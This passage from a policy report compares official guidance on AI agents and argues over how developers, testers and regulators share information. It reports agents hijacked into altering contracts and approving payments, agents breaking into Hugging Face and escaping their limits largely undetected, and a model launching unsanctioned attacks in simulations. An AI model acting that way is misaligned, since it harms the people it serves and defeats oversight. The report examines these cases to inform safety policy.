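| IMDA | Give agents only the tools they need; don't let users grant an agent more authority than they have; require approval for irreversible actions such as payments; audit the approvals | Practices gathered from "leading companies" |
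| DRCF | Limit personal data to what the task needs; keep logs that can explain decisions to the people affected; give human reviewers real power to intervene; monitor agents | Mostly research, official reports and responses to a public call |

The cyber agencies' first instruction conflicts most with what companies are doing. The agencies illustrate the risks with an invented company whose purchasing agent has broad access to the company's email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

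A manufacturer that took the guidance literally wouldn't let an agent handle payments at all. The UK's cyber agency helped write that guidance, yet the UK's financial regulator is supervising trials of agents that make payments. IMDA takes a middle position and allows an agent to pay once a person has approved. A company could reasonably start with the strict rule and relax it as it learns, since the cyber agencies also recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages.

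The joint guidance recommends more than 100 practices but doesn't rank them. A bank's security team could work through the list, but a small manufacturer might not know where to begin. Removing the agent's permission to edit bank details would probably do more good than cryptographically signing commands, and take less effort.

IMDA's advice on human approval is more practical. IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests instead of long logs, training people to spot common failures such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, and regularly checking that approvals still work. A company could check this by adding a harmless forged invoice to the queue each month and counting how many clerks approve it.

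Neither IMDA nor the cyber agencies give figures for how often manual approval catches a mistake. The agencies also recommend automatic checks, but a company can't tell from the guidance which to rely on. Anthropic has reported that in its coding agent, software that blocks risky actions led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval, though that result may not apply to payments.

UK advice has more legal force. The DRCF paper stresses that an agent's independence doesn't reduce a company's responsibility to obey the law. The CMA can decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it. The ICO expects organisations to record the reasons for decisions and to assess risks to people's data in advance when those risks are high. It will also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which will probably cover some concerns about agents.

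### Agents that deal with other companies' agents

Most of this advice assumes that a company can control what its agent encounters. A company has less of that control if its suppliers also use agents to send invoices and negotiate prices.

In August 2026, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, produced a framework covering this situation for Australia's industry department. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest case, the manufacturer runs every agent and can switch any of them off. If its agent trades on a platform with suppliers' agents, all the companies follow agreed rules, but none can control the others' agents. On the open internet, the agent may deal with strangers who haven't agreed to any rules.

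A deployer can use the framework to work out which case it is in, choose suitable controls and decide whether to deploy. For example, before joining a trading platform, the manufacturer could ask who could remove a supplier's agent that started sending false invoices. If nobody could, the manufacturer might keep payments off the platform.

For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act and note where nobody can. This is more useful than a list that seems to make the deployer responsible for everything. They consulted ten named people about industry practice, so the framework draws partly on deployers' experience. It focuses on how agents deal with each other, not on how people supervise them, and doesn't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents.

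Technical standards could solve some of these problems without every company having to read a guide. CAISI launched a programme to develop such standards in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the programme into three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

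NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) mainly addresses the people who build agents and the connections between them. At its launch, it gave deployers no instructions for running an agent, but it invited them to comment on security and identity and to join listening sessions about what was holding back adoption in their industries. NIST describes the planned guidelines as voluntary. It also promises security evaluations that would help consumers compare products, which would turn test results directly into advice.

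The initiative is meant to get companies to adopt agents widely and with confidence. Less than three months later, two other US agencies co-signed the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. These positions are compatible if better standards gradually make more tasks low-risk, but a company deciding what to do this year gets two rather different messages from the same government.

### From tests to published advice

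Singapore offers the clearest example of work with a developer leading to official advice. In August 2025, Google and three Singapore agencies, including IMDA, opened a sandbox for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* explains that they wanted to learn how such agents behave in real-world settings and use the findings to guide later work. They tried the agents on three public-sector uses over four months, including quality assurance testing, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI agents sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks*.

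In May 2026, the partners published their report, which describes efficiency gains, security weaknesses and privacy risks. *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), says the report also recommends best practices for using the agents safely. The partners therefore both ran the trial and wrote the advice, much as was proposed in 2024.

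The sandbox's link to Singapore's main framework is less clear. IMDA updated the framework on May 20, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the changes to industry feedback and new case studies. IMDA took part in both, so the sandbox may well have influenced the framework, but no documented link connects a particular sandbox result to a particular instruction.

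The link from findings to advice is easier to trace in two British examples. UK AISI used its sycophancy experiment as the basis for its advice on asking chatbots questions, and the FCA drew partly on its supervised trials for its October examples of good and poor practice. But UK AISI's advice is about conversation, and the FCA worked more with financial firms than with agent developers.

An incident can also prompt officials to repeat existing advice. On August 10, 2026, ABC News reported on the agent that had tampered with an Australian gym's bookings. By the next day, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) had reported an official reminder to use AI carefully. The reminder referred to the joint guidance from May rather than giving a new instruction. That guidance already warned that agents may find loopholes their users didn't intend.

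The joint guidance itself has no such documented route. It covers hijacking at length and refers readers to threat lists from OWASP and MITRE, but not to the hijacking tests that the US and UK institutes had published more than a year earlier. The agencies may have doubted that tests were ready to support advice. They write that gaps in current methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agents' security, and they ask researchers to share their results.

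Later tests support at least one of the guidance's instructions, which is to give agents explicit rules about what they must not do. In UK AISI's replay of the July attack, published five months later, such a rule usually stopped Claude Mythos 5. A revised edition of the guidance could cite that result.

### Much less for individuals

Nearly all of this advice is for organisations. The joint guidance has no section for someone using an agent at home. IMDA's framework has a section on users, but it mostly covers what organisations should do for them, such as telling them what the agent can do, what data it can access and what users are responsible for. IMDA also suggests letting users set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount, but they can do this only if the developer has built the setting.

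The DRCF paper discusses consumers at length, but mainly to explain companies' duties to them. It warns that people may not know which company to complain to when several agents have handled a purchase. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, is developing more material on media literacy. This may help people understand AI, but it is not advice on what to do about a fake shop.

Singapore's IMDA has gone further by publishing a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can give access to their own files and messages. The case study is for individuals as well as companies, and warns that OpenClaw has few built-in security controls, so users have to add their own. Its advice draws on the framework and on the experience of government agencies and companies such as Grab. People who install such an agent at home need this advice more than most, because they have no IT department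 and may have no vendor to call.

There is a good reason to concentrate on companies. If a bank limits what agents can spend, it protects every customer, including those who never read advice. But individuals still decide which accounts to connect and which requests to approve. A useful guide for shoppers could be very short:

- Give the agent a card with a low limit.
- Make it ask before it pays a new shop.
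- Don't connect your email unless the task needs it.
- If something looks wrong, tell your bank the same day.

A developer could show these instructions when someone first connects a card, which would reach more people than a government website. The developer could also measure how many users then set a limit.

### Whether anyone follows the advice

According to Baker McKenzie, the May update to Singapore's framework includes case studies of organisations that put it into practice, on problems such as third-party agents and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. IMDA had invited organisations to submit examples, so the case studies show that organisations can follow the advice, but not how many do.

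According to Thian's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*, Singapore's government is preparing to give agents to about 150,000 public officers, and its technology agency is building a registry of who owns each agent and what it does. This fits IMDA's advice to tie each agent to a responsible person or department, though the agency might have built a registry even without that advice.

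Evidence about other countries mostly describes conditions before the guidance came out. Members of the OpenID Foundation had reported that insurers' AI agents were logged in as human adjusters, which the cyber agencies advise against. Those reports came before May, so they show why companies needed the advice but not whether companies ignored it.

An agency could test fairly cheaply whether its advice changes what companies do. It could send a one-page version to 1,000 randomly chosen companies that use agents, send nothing to another 1,000, and ask all of them six months later whether their agents have separate logins. If nearly all of them replied, and 30% of the companies that received nothing had separate logins, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 36% among those that received the advice.

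Some companies would exaggerate how well they follow the advice, so the agency should also inspect a sample. It would still need to check whether companies with separate logins lose less money to fraud, because a company can follow the advice without becoming safer.

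## Whether the collaboration can be trusted and sustained

An agency can warn the manufacturer about payments agents only if developers keep telling the agency how those agents fail and its government lets it publish. In the US and the UK, both conditions depend largely on arrangements that companies and officials can withdraw from.

### Partnership, law or outside scrutiny

OpenAI and Anthropic favour continuing partnership, and their work with UK AISI in 2025 is the best evidence for partnership. Lawmakers would find it hard to list in advance everything the companies gave the testers, from unfinished safeguards to weekly meetings. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials that partnership with leading labs had made NIST's experts "a trusted resource" for developers. He also asked them to let the US centre publish its research as far as possible, because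 open findings help later researchers.

But an agreement covers only the companies that choose to join. Suppose ten developers sell payments agents, and each handles a million sessions a month. Eight cooperate with the government, and their agents pay a thief once in 100,000 sessions, or 80 times a month. The other two don't, and their agents pay a thief once in 10,000 sessions, or 200 times a month. Even if the eight reported every theft, the government would learn of only 29% of the total. Meta was still resisting federal review in June 2026, after its main American rivals had agreed to it, though that doesn't show its agents are less safe.

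Several people want legal duties for this reason. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Democratic support. It would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The chief executive of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, wants mandatory reporting of agent attacks, as The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents* reports.

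Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators gave a different reason for legislation in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). They want a statute to restrain officials as well as companies, so that a developer knows what could lead the government to restrict its model and how to appeal.

Supporters of outside scrutiny point out that the government and the developer may both prefer silence, the developer to protect its sales and the agency to protect a source, a favoured industry or its own reputation. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration in October to open testing to universities, independent research organisations and other qualified evaluators (Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

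These outsiders also currently depend on developers' goodwill. Chris Painter, president of METR, told Congress that METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI invited it to. Johnson reports that such researchers may publish some findings, including those about potentially catastrophic risks, but that nondisclosure agreements cover other parts of their work. A developer that dislikes a report can invite someone else next time. A law giving outsiders access would put them in a much stronger position, so the reasons for outside scrutiny are partly reasons to impose legal duties on developers.

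### The American record in 2026

In May 2026 the voluntary approach seemed to be working. The US centre, then called CAISI, had agreements with five leading developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

A month later, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, later asked the commerce secretary to explain the pause and reported that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements.

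Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. If the US government published the faults of foreign models but not domestic ones, it would be helping American companies more than their customers. One joint assessment isn't enough to show that it has such a policy, and Khanna complains that CAISI had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

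The centre also kept losing its leaders. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Chris Fall replaced him and left in July, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) first reported. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), but Khanna cites reports that the White House forced both men out. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but almost 16 weeks later the centre still had no permanent head and NIST's director was doing both jobs.

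Two unnamed former officials say the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

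#### Hacking tests and the NSA

The June order, Executive Order 14409, gave much of the work on cyber risks to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. According to Budd, the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, which probably leaves the NSA with more influence. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

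It makes sense to involve the NSA because it knows how foreign governments attack computer systems, and because publishing a working attack could help those governments. But these tests measure what a model could do to someone else's network. The manufacturer wouldn't learn from them how easily a forged invoice fools its payments agent, or whether a clerk would notice, so even an excellent programme would leave most of the 2024 proposal undone.

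The administration finalised the voluntary tests at the start of August without explaining what it would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). That month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

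Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, went to court to find out what the framework requires, which companies take part and what legal authority the administration has for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the group agreed to narrow its request. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them.

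The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list, which includes the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies. Those messages identify "trusted partners" whom the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The government says revealing them would expose confidential customer lists and harm national security. This may justify withholding customers' names, but it's a weaker reason to withhold every line of a framework that companies are supposed to join by choice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite September's agreement.

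#### How voluntary the arrangements are

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The two sides then negotiated in private, and the department lifted the order after 18 days. A manufacturer whose payments agent ran on Fable 5 would have needed another way to pay its suppliers.

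The U.S. Senate letter says the department cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak. On June 26, OpenAI also limited access to its newest model after talks with the administration. The senators asked whether officials had raised the prospect of export controls to get companies to change their models.

If they did, the American system is less voluntary than its name suggests. A company that can lose its product overnight has a strong incentive to agree to tests, but the public can't see what it agreed to. Companies may become guarded, which is the main drawback of compulsion, without getting the published rules and rights of appeal that a law would normally provide.

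#### What Congress has proposed

In June a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

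Putting the centre into law would make it harder for a president to close it, but wouldn't by itself give the centre a director or stop the White House from holding back its reports.

In their October letter, Cantwell and Rounds asked for a larger role for the centre, by then called CAISSI. They wanted it to lead the development of measurable safety and security standards and to become a federal testing site along with the national laboratories. Johnson presents this as a call to make standards mandatory, though the quoted passages would also fit voluntary standards. Cantwell has argued elsewhere that federal agencies must lead the testing of advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

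In the US in 2026, more developers signed up while the government became less open about its work with them. Most arguments for legal duties are based on the expectation that developers, rather than the government, will withdraw. A law that bound only developers wouldn't have kept the government open. Congress would also need to tell the centre what it must publish and when, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.

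### Publication in Britain

UK AISI kept publishing findings that an institute protecting its partners would have been unlikely to publish. Its August account of the July incident was embarrassing for the institute itself. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had launched unsanctioned attacks in simulations. It also published findings about Claude Mythos 5 that were bad for Anthropic, which has an economic partnership with the institute's ministry.

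Outsiders still don't know what UK AISI has left out of its publications. It could announce each major test at the start, without naming an unreleased model, and later record whether it published the result. If it started 20 tests and published results from 12, readers would know to ask about the other eight.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* rates UK AISI well above CAISI, its American counterpart. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is some evidence for that rating, but companies choose whom to credit, and some of CAISI's findings may be classified. CAISI's 2025 attack on ChatGPT Agent shows that the agency had the skill to find serious flaws, at least at that time.

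The comparison also makes White House control harder to judge. UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer counts such links as a strength because they give the institute influence across government. A link to a head of government can help an agency get its advice adopted, but it can also be used to keep the agency's findings from the public. The agency's publications are the best evidence of which is happening.

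Britain's openness is a matter of policy, and UK AISI can't require a company to keep giving it access. In the July 2024 King's Speech, the government promised to seek legislation that would place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. After the July 2026 break-ins, a UK regulator said it was monitoring developments, which, as The Next Web points out, doesn't commit anyone to new rules.

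### What developers must report

The EU and California already require some reports. The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
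| Incidents to report | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that causes injury or death |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases |
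| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Companies that sell those systems must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in the worst cases.

A single stolen payment would probably fall below both thresholds. The discovery that clerks approve 90% of forged requests probably would too, because it isn't an incident. California's definition could even miss a large break-in, because most of its categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. But if an agent attacks another company and nobody is hurt, the developer's lawyers could argue that the attack doesn't qualify.

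The reports also go to officials, and California exempts them from public records requests. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised annual summary. The summary may help lawmakers, but it would reach the manufacturer far too late to stop a new scam. Someone still has to turn urgent reports into advice.

A reporting deadline doesn't help with incidents the company hasn't noticed, and if reporting were the only requirement, a company with poor monitoring would have fewer incidents to report. According to Johnson, agents may have escaped their limits hundreds, and possibly tens of thousands, of times over several months without OpenAI's staff detecting it. Painter told Congress that companies now rely largely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. An inspector with access to a sample of logs could find incidents that both the staff and the monitors had missed.

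The EU also has a small enforcement team. The EU opened talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after the July incidents, and The Next Web notes that it had new enforcement powers at the time. In the US, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national rules so that companies don't face different laws in each state. If Congress overrode California's law with a weaker definition of an incident, officials could get less information than they do now.

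#### Agents that stay inside the company

A developer may keep its most capable agents for its own staff. The 2024 US agreements covered access to major new models before and after release, so a model that the company never plans to release may not trigger a test. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind refers to the company's frontier models, which could more easily include internal ones. UK AISI's sabotage tests imitate research inside an AI company, so the institute is studying the risks of internal agents even without a right to inspect the real ones.

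California's law deals with this more directly by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU's Act generally applies once a company puts a model on the market, and its preamble excludes some models that companies use only for internal processes. Cantwell and Rounds want new standards to cover the places where companies develop, train, test and use AI internally. The July incidents are a good argument for this, because several of the agents involved were working in tests rather than serving customers.

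### Whether disputes make companies less open

Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, as The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) recounts. An appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, though in August another federal court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.

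Anthropic and the government kept cooperating despite their dispute. Anthropic's testing agreement was still in force in May, the White House invited the company to its August meeting about the hacking tests, and an Anthropic co-founder joined President Trump at a press briefing in September. The company also disclosed its models' break-ins. But public appearances show little about how freely its engineers talk to government testers, and Anthropic may have kept cooperating because stopping would have made the dispute worse.

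Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning could do lasting damage, because a developer needs that ability to repair an agent when testers find a fault. If the government treats it as a threat, companies have a reason to give up some of the control that makes joint testing useful.

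The June order gives companies a more direct reason to be careful about reporting vulnerabilities, although it's unclear who found the jailbreak behind it. Suppose a developer thinks one vulnerability report in 50 will lead to an 18-day shutdown. Each report would cost it almost nine hours of sales on average, not counting the cost of any fix. A developer that reports dozens of minor flaws to the government would expect to lose much more than one that stops looking.

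Lawsuits can have a similar effect. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI had let outsiders investigate the attack, and other developers' lawyers may now advise against doing so. It is too early to know whether this will happen. The threat of a lawsuit also gives developers a reason to prevent such attacks. A law could bar the use of an independent investigator's conclusions in court but leave the underlying records available as evidence, which would keep much of that incentive.

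### How other industries have handled this

Drug companies often pay for studies of their own products after release. *Contribution of industry funded post-marketing studies to drug safety* (Spelsberg, Prugger and colleagues, 2017) examined 558 such studies in Germany. Half planned to include at least 600 patients. The researchers couldn't identify any reports of side effects from the studies, and could confirm publication in a scientific journal for fewer than 1%. The companies' contracts bound the participating doctors to strict confidentiality.

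This closely parallels a developer that pays for a study, controls the records and limits what researchers may say. It doesn't show that company funding always fails, because some of these studies may really have been for marketing. Agents are also easier to monitor than drugs, since their logs record far more than a doctor learns from a patient's occasional visits.

Legal duties improve on this, but companies can still report late. US law gives drug companies 15 days to report a serious and unexpected side effect. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) studied about 1.6 million such reports and found that about 10% were late. Reports were more likely to be late if the patient had died. AI developers would face the same temptation to delay the worst news, and regulators know much less about how many incidents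 to expect from agents than from drugs.

A reporting system can miss a lot even when nobody is hiding anything. The US health department's inspector general found in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) that hospital staff had reported only 14% of the harmful events that Medicare patients experienced. For 62% of all the events, staff hadn't thought they needed to file a report. IBM's agent developers similarly overlooked some risks outside their own roles.

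Searching records can find far more harm than voluntary reporting. Classen and colleagues (2011) compared methods of detecting harm using 795 patient records from three hospitals. Trained reviewers searched the records for signs of trouble, such as the use of an antidote, and found 354 harmful events. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. An agent developer could similarly search its logs for payments that users later reversed. The comparison with hospitals is weaker for harms that don't appear in the logs, such as a supplier never getting paid. The hospital reporting systems were also mainly for internal use, not for reporting to a government.

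Financial sandboxes show that supervised trials can attract companies without compulsion. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised about 15% more capital over the two years after entering the FCA's sandbox. The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms in its first group were continuing towards a wider launch. However, these figures measure commercial success, and an unsafe payments agent could also attract investors. The evidence is closely relevant to the FCA's own AI trials but offers little guidance on how to get information from a large developer that doesn't need a regulator's help to raise money.

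Aviation combines all three approaches. The US National Transportation Safety Board has legal power to obtain evidence and is separate from the regulator that certifies aircraft. Manufacturers and airlines still take part in its investigations because they know the equipment best. The law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from helping. The board can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but by its own count recipients have accepted more than 80% of them.

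RAND, a research organisation, warned in *Safety in the Skies* (2000) that this arrangement could let companies with a financial interest in the outcome influence an investigation. It advised the board to use more independent experts and rely less on the companies. Investigators of AI agents would need the same protection, and probably more of it, because the developer may be the only one able to rerun the agent.

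Pilots and other aviation workers can report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 because people were reluctant to report to the regulator, which could punish them. NASA removes names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports. A similar service for AI agents could let a clerk report that an agent nearly sent a payment to a thief, without exposing the clerk's employer. A separate body could keep the power to demand logs.

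The comparison with aviation is weakest at the start of an investigation. Everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, and crashes are rare enough for the NTSB to study each one closely. Agents may cause thousands of small losses that look like ordinary fraud or clerical error, so an investigator would first have to find them and choose which to examine.
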